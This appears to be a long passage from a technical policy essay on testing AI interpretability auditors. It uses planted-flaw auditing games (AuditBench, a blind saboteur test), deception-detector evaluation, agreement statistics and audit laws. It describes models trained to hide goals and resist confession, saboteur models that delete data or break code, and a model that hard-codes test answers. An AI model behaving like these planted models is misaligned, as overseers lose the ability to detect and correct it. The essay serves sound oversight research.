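If three of four attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so auditors might nearly always succeed or usually fail. All four teams examined the same model, so the interval describes only how often such teams would solve that one game. Estimating how often auditors find hidden objectives in general would require testing them on many models with different flaws.

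A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If an auditor's true sensitivity is s, the chance of finding n planted problems out of n is sⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the false-positive rate of an auditor who correctly clears n sound models.

| Number of models, all judged correctly | If all are flawed, sensitivity is at least | If all are sound, the false-positive rate is at most |
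|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

An auditor who finds 29 of 30 planted problems can claim a sensitivity of only about 85%. Claiming 95% takes 59 models if the auditor misses nothing, and 93 if the auditor misses one problem. The problems also have to differ, because finding 59 copies of one problem would show only that the auditor is good at finding that problem.

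### AuditBench

AuditBench, from February 2026, has 56 models, many more than the first game. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also penalising confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of discouraging confession gives four versions of each behaviour.

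The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten matched the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

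| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper (the model continues raw text outside the chat format) | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper (the model writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper (the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
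| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes and runs many varied prompts. It greatly improved tools that had added nothing on their own, and none of these three tools requires access to the model's activations. But in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

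The interpretability tools helped with only some models. When the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had only imitated evasive answers, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models trained on demonstrations instead. When training had also penalised confessions, the white-box tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average. Because the agent had no access to the training data, these results isolate the contribution of interpretability better than the first game did, but a better agent might have used the tools more effectively.

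Some individual results are more encouraging. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found the bias in 8 runs, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it found the bias in 14 runs. But it did slightly better using text completion with a helper, finding the bias in 15 runs.

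Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. If an audit had a sensitivity of 22%, a clean result would lower the 10% chance of a problem in the earlier example to about 8%. The large number of runs makes the success rate for these 14 behaviours quite precise, but it provides much less evidence about other behaviours, because repeating a run does not add a new behaviour to the sample.

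### Why good tools can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence when they tested it alone but still fail to improve the agent's success. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool it had. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available, and when it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Other tools distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct it had never learned, so the agent spent time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed.

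Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model's solutions worked only on the tests.

Human auditors may handle some of this better. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggled in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. But people can also ignore a tool or follow a false lead, so testing the tools separately isn't enough. Whoever commissions an audit should test the auditors with the tools they will use.

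### Why some of the models must be sound

An auditor who reports a problem in every model will have a sensitivity of 100%, but the reports will be worthless. Only testing the auditor on models with nothing wrong can reveal this. Including such models also makes the test more like a real audit, because auditors who know every model has a flaw have a reason to keep looking until they find one.

AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but its scores don't measure an audit's sensitivity. The agent knows that there is a hidden behaviour and gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. If an agent knew the list of 14 behaviours, it could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than agents do with the best tool. The original Llama model may also have quirks of its own, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them.

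*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic that included sound models. Three of the five models would sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two would not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and then one researcher had two hours to judge the models. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both sound models, so all five judgements were right.

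This was a behavioural audit, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide. The sample is also tiny. Finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

The researcher was needed because the agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged individual acts of sabotage correctly, but these got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An interpretability team that reports only a feature's average activity could likewise miss a rare but serious case.

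Even the two sound models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the two had behaved as well as the released models, the average scores alone would have exposed all the saboteurs. Sound models should therefore get the same kind and amount of extra training as the flawed ones, without the flaw. Otherwise auditors may succeed by noticing that someone has tampered with a model, which doesn't show whether they can find a particular problem.

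### Readable traces of narrow training

All these tests use flaws that researchers planted. Whether the results apply to problems that arise by accident depends partly on how similar the two kinds of problem look inside a model.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models that other researchers or members of their own team had trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. These differences were related to the planted topic even though the text was not. When the researchers translated one of them into words, they got "culinary". When they added such a difference to the model's activations,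 the model wrote text much like its training data.

An AI agent with this information identified the general topic or aim of the training for 91% of the models. Agents that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. For detailed descriptions of the training, the rates were 30% and 1%, respectively. But broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

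Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do slightly better by representing baking all the time. As this explanation implies, removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their narrow training data. In two of three cases, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text.

A team could therefore do well on planted problems by finding a side effect of the planting. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may be easier to audit for this reason. The method of Minder and colleagues also needs the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have. A developer can partly meet this need by giving the auditor earlier checkpoints.

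### When nobody can be sure that a model is deceiving

Testing whether auditors can find deception requires models that really deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, rather than misleading them without a plan, as a stick insect misleads predators.

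Many test models may give wrong answers without trying to deceive anyone. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a reflex. Researchers can also mistake role-play for deception. In one standard test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

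Training a flaw into the model doesn't solve this, because ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes or wants. Training on synthetic documents can give it a new belief, but researchers have to check whether it did with the same methods they would use to check any other model's beliefs. For today's models, a chain of thought that states an intention to deceive is a good label. But a test that uses these labels can't show whether a detector works when the model doesn't write down its intention.

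Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones. Claims about behaviour are much easier to test. Researchers can usually tell from the logs whether a model tampered with its monitoring, so they can label those cases without establishing the model's intent. This is another reason to state the claim in terms of what the model does.

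### A test on problems that nobody planted

The most direct evidence on natural behaviour comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026). They collected odd behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. For each one, an agent changed something in the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. This gave them true answers about what influences the model, without anyone having to guess its motives.

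They then asked another agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. None improved the predictions. This held for two target models, three families of predicting agent and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

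The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but an agent could already see these in the transcript. The tools almost never indicated that one caused the other. Some readouts helped, but others left out the relevant information or were misleading, which cancelled out the gains.

This result should lower confidence that success with planted problems carries over to natural ones, but it isn't conclusive, because the task changed as well as the origin of the behaviour. A tool could be poor at predicting the effect of an edit and still be good at finding a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that a more sophisticated one, such as fooling a grader, might have a clearer representation inside the model. They still regard causal claims based on such tools, including those in Anthropic's system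 cards, as only suggestive.

### More realistic test models

Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data as a simple remedy. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the planted topic greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic, but the planted facts also became weaker in one small model.

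Later work found this remedy unreliable. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare mixed and unmixed training in eight cases. Mixing made the planted behaviour harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models' activations showed almost no trace of the planted behaviour even without mixing, so mixing had little to fix.

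*The Model Organism Lottery* gives the clearest evidence of how much the training method matters. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, with about a billion weights each, to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "student" models on answers from models that either had a quirk or were told to act as if they did.

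The investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained models. The rate was 10.8% for models whose developers' normal preference training had been altered to include the quirk, and 5.6% for students of models that had learned the quirk by comparing preferred and rejected answers. An auditor tested on only one of these groups could therefore appear to find anywhere from about 6% to 41% of the same quirks. These are small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to large ones, but the spread is a good reason to distrust a score based on a single training method.

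Wang and colleagues propose checking that a test model still resembles the original in other ways. It should keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and its reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated tasks. To restore qualities that the planting has damaged, they move the model's weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights after planting, and q is the fraction of the change that is kept. In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, keeping 80% of the change left the rate of biased answers about the same. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak. As q fell, the model's normalised score for medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means no difference from the original.

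More realistic models are not always harder to audit. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 163 models with planted biases about patients' sex, age or race. Among the models with a racial bias, an interpretability tool detected more of the bias in those that kept more of their medical knowledge, but among those with a bias about sex, it detected less in the models that kept better conversational skills.

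To measure what interpretability adds, researchers also need to compare auditors who differ only in whether they have interpretability tools. In *Pando* (2026), a model learns a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Every auditing agent sees the same ten decisions by the model and must predict new ones, but only some also see an interpretability tool's output for those ten decisions. Any consistent difference in their predictions comes from the tool. Real audits could do the same by giving one analyst only the transcripts and another both the transcripts and the model's internals.

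Nobody knows which training method produces problems most like natural ones, so a sensible test would use several methods and report the auditors' sensitivity for each, with the lowest figure as prominent as the average. A low score is more informative than a high one, because auditors who can't find a planted flaw that leaves obvious traces will probably struggle with a subtler one, but those who find it may have relied on the traces.

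### Regular tests for auditors

Medical laboratories already take proficiency tests. An outside organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows, the laboratories analyse them as they would patients' samples, and the organiser compares their results with the known contents. Interpretability auditors could take similar tests, whoever runs them.

Something similar already exists for trojans, a kind of planted problem in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme on trojans. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams competed over several rounds to detect them. The organisers kept the test models secret, and the US standards institute NIST published a leaderboard.

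The programme showed why auditors would need to take such tests repeatedly. Methods that worked for image recognition often failed on language, and those that relied on statistical oddities in a model's weights were much less effective on large models. The teams also found natural trojans, which are weaknesses that models develop without any attacker. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. Reese and colleagues note that someone could exploit such weaknesses like planted triggers, so test organisers could include them after confirming them by experiment.

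One round of a test for interpretability auditors could look like this:

| What to decide | Example |
|---|---|
| Flawed models | Ten, with different flaws and at least three training methods |
| Sound models | Ten, with similar extra training but no planted flaw |
| What the auditors know | The claims to test and the tools allowed, but not how many models are flawed |
| Answers | One verdict for each model, with a probability and, if there is a problem, one description of it |
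| Marking | Judges who don't know which auditor wrote the answer compare it with the planted flaw |
| Pass mark | At least seven flaws found and no more than one false alarm |

This would be enough to tell the strict audit firm from the lenient one in the earlier example. The strict firm, which finds 80% of problems, would find at least seven of ten about 88% of the time. The lenient firm, which finds 40%, would do so only about 5% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the strict firm would also stay within the limit on false alarms 91% of the time. It would pass both parts about 80% of the time. Because even the strict firm would fail about 20% of the time, a firm that fails should get a second round before it loses any work.

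Ten flawed models are too few to show that a firm finds 95% of problems. The organisers could combine results from several rounds, but only while the firm keeps roughly the same staff, tools and procedure. They would also need new models for each round, because auditors who have seen the answers can't take the same test again.

A full audit can take months, so firms couldn't carry out twenty of them for a test, and a test with shorter audits would measure only how well they do short audits. To test full audits, a developer could occasionally plant a flaw in one of two copies of its model and give the auditors both without saying which is which. A third party would hold a sealed record of the flaw and the hashes of both copies, and reveal it after the auditors had submitted their findings but before they published the report. The developer would have to keep the flawed copy on isolated machines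 and delete it afterwards, so that nobody released it by mistake.

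## Having the analysis repeated

Planted problems show how often an audit team misses things in general, but not whether it reached the right conclusion about the model it was hired to examine. To check that, someone else has to repeat the work, which can mean three different things.

The easiest way to repeat an analysis is to rerun the first team's code on the same data. This catches numbers copied wrongly into the report, missing files, and results that depend on a setting nobody wrote down. Every audit should include a rerun, but it will repeat mistakes in the code, such as reading the wrong layer.

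A fresh analysis catches more problems. A second team receives the claim, the model and the raw material, but not the first team's code or conclusions. It is unlikely to make exactly the same programming mistakes, and it will make its own choices about layers, thresholds and borderline cases.

Two teams using the same kind of tool can both be misled by it, and only testing the conclusion with a different method is likely to reveal this. For example, researchers can switch off a neuron by setting it to zero or by giving it a value from an unrelated input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the results of these two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons.

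*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a different method helped. Two peer-reviewed papers studied small networks trained to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects). One concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them, and the other that they sort permutations into families called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both papers had overlooked and proposed an explanation that covers both.

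Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. A good explanation should let the program guarantee high accuracy without trying every input. Their programs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, which shows that a conclusion can pass peer review and still be incomplete. Nobody can yet calculate such a guarantee this way for a large language model.

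### How much competent teams disagree

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ran from 0.89 (slightly less likely) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Two teams picked at random would disagree about significance 44% of the time.

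*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar exercise with brain scans, which is closer to interpretability because the analysis has many steps. Seventy teams, nearly all with published work in the field, received scans of 108 people making risky choices. They had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

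For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, so two teams picked at random would give different answers roughly three times in ten.

Some of this disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that were nearly the reverse of most others. At least four of these teams had not separated the brain's response to a possible gain from its response to doing the task at all. Rerunning their code would have reproduced the reversed maps. But many teams with very similar maps gave different answers, apparently because they set thresholds and drew the boundaries of brain regions differently. When the researchers combined the maps statistically, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses.

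Bias doesn't clearly explain the spread either. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 teams that tested the same hypothesis on the same immigration data. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it. Neither the researchers' competence nor their prior beliefs explained the differences. However, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites evidence that researchers for and against immigration tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

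Analysts may disagree less when the evidence is strong. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* covers 38 analyses of another kind of brain recording. At least 80% of groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the whole sample, but agreement was lower on hypotheses with weaker support in earlier research. Auditors looking for faint signs of a hidden goal will probably also agree less often.

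### The closest exercise in interpretability

No published study seems to have had dozens of teams independently analyse the same language model. Anthropic's first auditing game had four teams, but it tested whether they could find a planted answer, not how much they would agree about an ordinary model.

The nearest substitute is a study by one person. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in a standard search for circuits in GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, recording which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was.

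Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Holding constant the most influential choice, the measure of how well a circuit performs, lowered the disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale left circuit size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on the layers.

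These figures don't predict how often two audit teams would disagree. Mahale gave every combination equal weight, whereas experienced teams might avoid many of them, and the study covers one small model and one task. Circuits of a given size also agreed more than random ones did, so their agreement wasn't only chance. But a company that files the result of a single analysis can't tell whether most other reasonable analyses would agree.

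Méloux and colleagues showed that incompatible explanations can meet the same criteria, so a second team can differ from the first without either making a mistake. An audit should therefore compare the teams' verdicts on the claim before comparing their explanations. If the verdicts differ, the teams can swap one choice at a time, such as the layer or the threshold, until they find which one causes the difference.

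### What the first team has to keep

| Record | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Code and software versions | To rerun the analysis and find where two analyses diverge |
| Prompts, including instructions to AI agents | Because different wording can lead an agent to a different conclusion |
| Random seeds | To tell a real difference from a chance one |
| Activations | To check the analysis on exactly the same numbers |
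| Scores before any threshold | To see whether the teams had different evidence or drew the line differently |
| Analyses tried and dropped | To judge the size of the search and see whether any result pointed the other way |
| Feature labels, with examples that fit and examples that don't | To label the features again without seeing the first team's labels |

Labels need strong evidence because researchers can keep using them without repeating the tests that supported them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) re-examined a component that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In 150 new examples, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

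A form with fixed boxes won't capture every decision. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an attempt to classify 1,120 choices that AI agents made while analysing data. About a third didn't fit the prepared list, and in one example, a choice that didn't fit changed the conclusion. Analysts should therefore also keep a dated log in their own words. Mahale's record of departures from the plan is a good model because it shows whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

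Activations are the only item that takes up much storage. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 16,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. Storing the activations from every layer for 5,000 runs of 1,000 tokens would take 16 terabytes, but storing one layer would take only 160 gigabytes. The team can save the layers its conclusions depend on and recompute the rest from the hashed weights, though the recomputed values can differ slightly between chips.

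### Measuring agreement

Suppose two auditors independently read the same 100 transcripts and flag those in which the model seems to be planning to tamper with its monitoring.

| | Second auditor flags | Second auditor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First auditor clears | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, which sounds impressive. But most transcripts are innocent, so two people flagging at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

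κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The auditors would both flag a transcript by chance 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time and both clear it 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time, so pₑ = 0.836. Kappa is 0.064/0.164, or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because so few transcripts were flagged, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.03 to 0.75.

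The same problem appeared in the brain scans. Pairs of teams typically agreed on 93–99% of the points in the brain, mainly because they agreed on which points were inactive. Among points that either team marked as active, the typical overlap was 6% or less. In Mahale's study, pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right in 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015.

Auditors should calculate kappa before they discuss the cases, and publish the whole table with it. A high kappa doesn't show that they are right, since two people with the same misconception can agree perfectly. Because one confirmed case could matter a great deal, a third person should read all 14 transcripts that either auditor flagged, not just the four that both flagged.

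### Repeats by AI agents

AI agents make it possible to repeat an analysis hundreds of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models analyse three datasets, including the football one, in 4,946 runs. Like the human teams, the agents reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs with identical settings, so a single run by one agent is a poor check on an analysis.

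The agents' instructions also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues found that agents told to look hard for supporting evidence were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to support the hypothesis than sceptical ones. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found larger effects, and agents given opposing beliefs often reported opposite conclusions. Whoever orders a repeat should therefore use neutral instructions and publish them.

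In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents invented results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. To catch such failures, the researchers had another agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every run. It approved 67% of them. It rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the reviewer may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made too.

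There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families to judge the relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%.

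The effective number of independent checks, when n checks have errors with an average correlation of ρ, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten checks and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent checks is 10/4.51, or about 2.2. Adding more checks of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Shared blind spots can make repeated checks much less useful. Suppose each of ten checks misses a given kind of problem 40% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss a problem is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 20% of problems fall into a blind spot that all ten checks share, and that each check independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each check still misses 40% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but the chance that all ten miss a problem is about 20%.

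The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.375, slightly below Kohli's figure. At that correlation, the chance that all ten checks miss a problem is highest when they share a total blind spot. If problems instead range smoothly from easy to hard, the same correlation can give about a 6% chance that all ten miss a problem, still about 600 times the chance for independent checks. Kohli tested language judgements on which people often disagree, so the correlation in audits may be higher or lower.

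### Grading who checked, with what model and on what evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) is a protocol that grades audits of or by AI agents from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | The agent or its operators | Another team in the same organisation | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
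| Underlying model and tools | The same | A different version, with some shared tools | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI components |
| Evidence | The agent's own account | Ordinary company logs | Signed logs with an outside witness | Records from secure hardware or with a cryptographic proof |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's account of itself. If a company won't disclose which models and tools it used, the middle grade can't exceed 1. AI may gather evidence, but a named person has to sign the opinion.

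The middle grade for Anthropic's white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 would probably be 0 or 1 wherever no person redid the work, because a Claude-based agent investigated a Claude model. Sharing interpretability tools can also be a weakness, because two agents from different vendors will both go wrong if they read the same mistaken feature labels.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit using an agent from the same model family would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. But they chose the inputs rather than measuring them, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The overall grade is also crude, since audits graded 1 range from useless to fairly good in their model. The three separate grades are still worth publishing, because readers can use them to see what "independent" means in a particular report.

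People's mistakes are not fully independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Still, a person rereading the transcripts doesn't share an AI agent's training, and a simple fixed program can check counts and thresholds without any AI. Adding one person and one such program would probably help more than adding another eight agents.

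### Cost and security

Developers will object that a second team doubles the cost and gives more people access to valuable weights. The security objection is easier to answer, because the second team can work on the developer's machines, as the first did, without anyone making another copy of the weights. Using a rival's AI model as a checker is riskier, because it could mean sending confidential activations to a competitor. An open-weight model avoids this risk because it can run on the developer's computers.

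Cost limits how much of an analysis can be repeated, especially with so few qualified auditors. Rerunning the code is cheap enough to do every time. A second team can focus its fresh analysis on the conclusions that the release depends on, plus a random sample of the others. If two of ten conclusions are wrong, redoing three at random has a 53% chance of including at least one of them, and redoing five has a 78% chance. If any of the second team's findings contradict the first team's, the second team should redo the rest.

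Someone outside both teams should draw the sample, and only after the first team has submitted its report. Auditors then have a reason to take care over all their results, as with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because they don't know which ones someone will check.

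## Requiring audits and inspecting the auditors

New York City was one of the first places to require audits of AI systems by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

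*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

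The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

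Even an employer that complies may reveal little. The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the audit reports a ratio of 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to test whether the tool picks good candidates.

### What the newer rules require

Laws on the most advanced AI models are clearer about whom they cover. Of the three states with such laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous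 year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. This mostly concerns the developer's framework, the published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If the developer promises in its framework to search each new model's activations for signs of a hidden goal, the auditor has to check that it did. Otherwise, the auditor has no clear duty to look. The framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company, but the developer chooses the methods, so it has a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver.

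Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". As Krywko reported, no such standards exist yet for the most advanced models. Accounting standards would require an auditor to gather enough evidence, but wouldn't specify how many planted problems a probe should find.

The law can fine a developer that skips the audit up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, but it sets no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly. Nobody has to recheck any of the audits. The state receives a redacted report, and the law gives it no express right to demand the full one. The developer must keep a full copy, but the auditor doesn't have to keep the working papers that an inspector would need.

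California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the law, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Applicants must disclose their proposed methods, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending IVOs that keep poor records or have serious conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not do the audits that the companion law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for prosecution.

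The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a legislative committee that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. She was right that registration doesn't show competence. But an inspector needs a list of auditors to inspect, and a public complaints procedure could be useful before anyone agrees on technical standards. The greater danger is that clients will treat a registration number as a mark of quality, especially since auditors must display it in their advertising.

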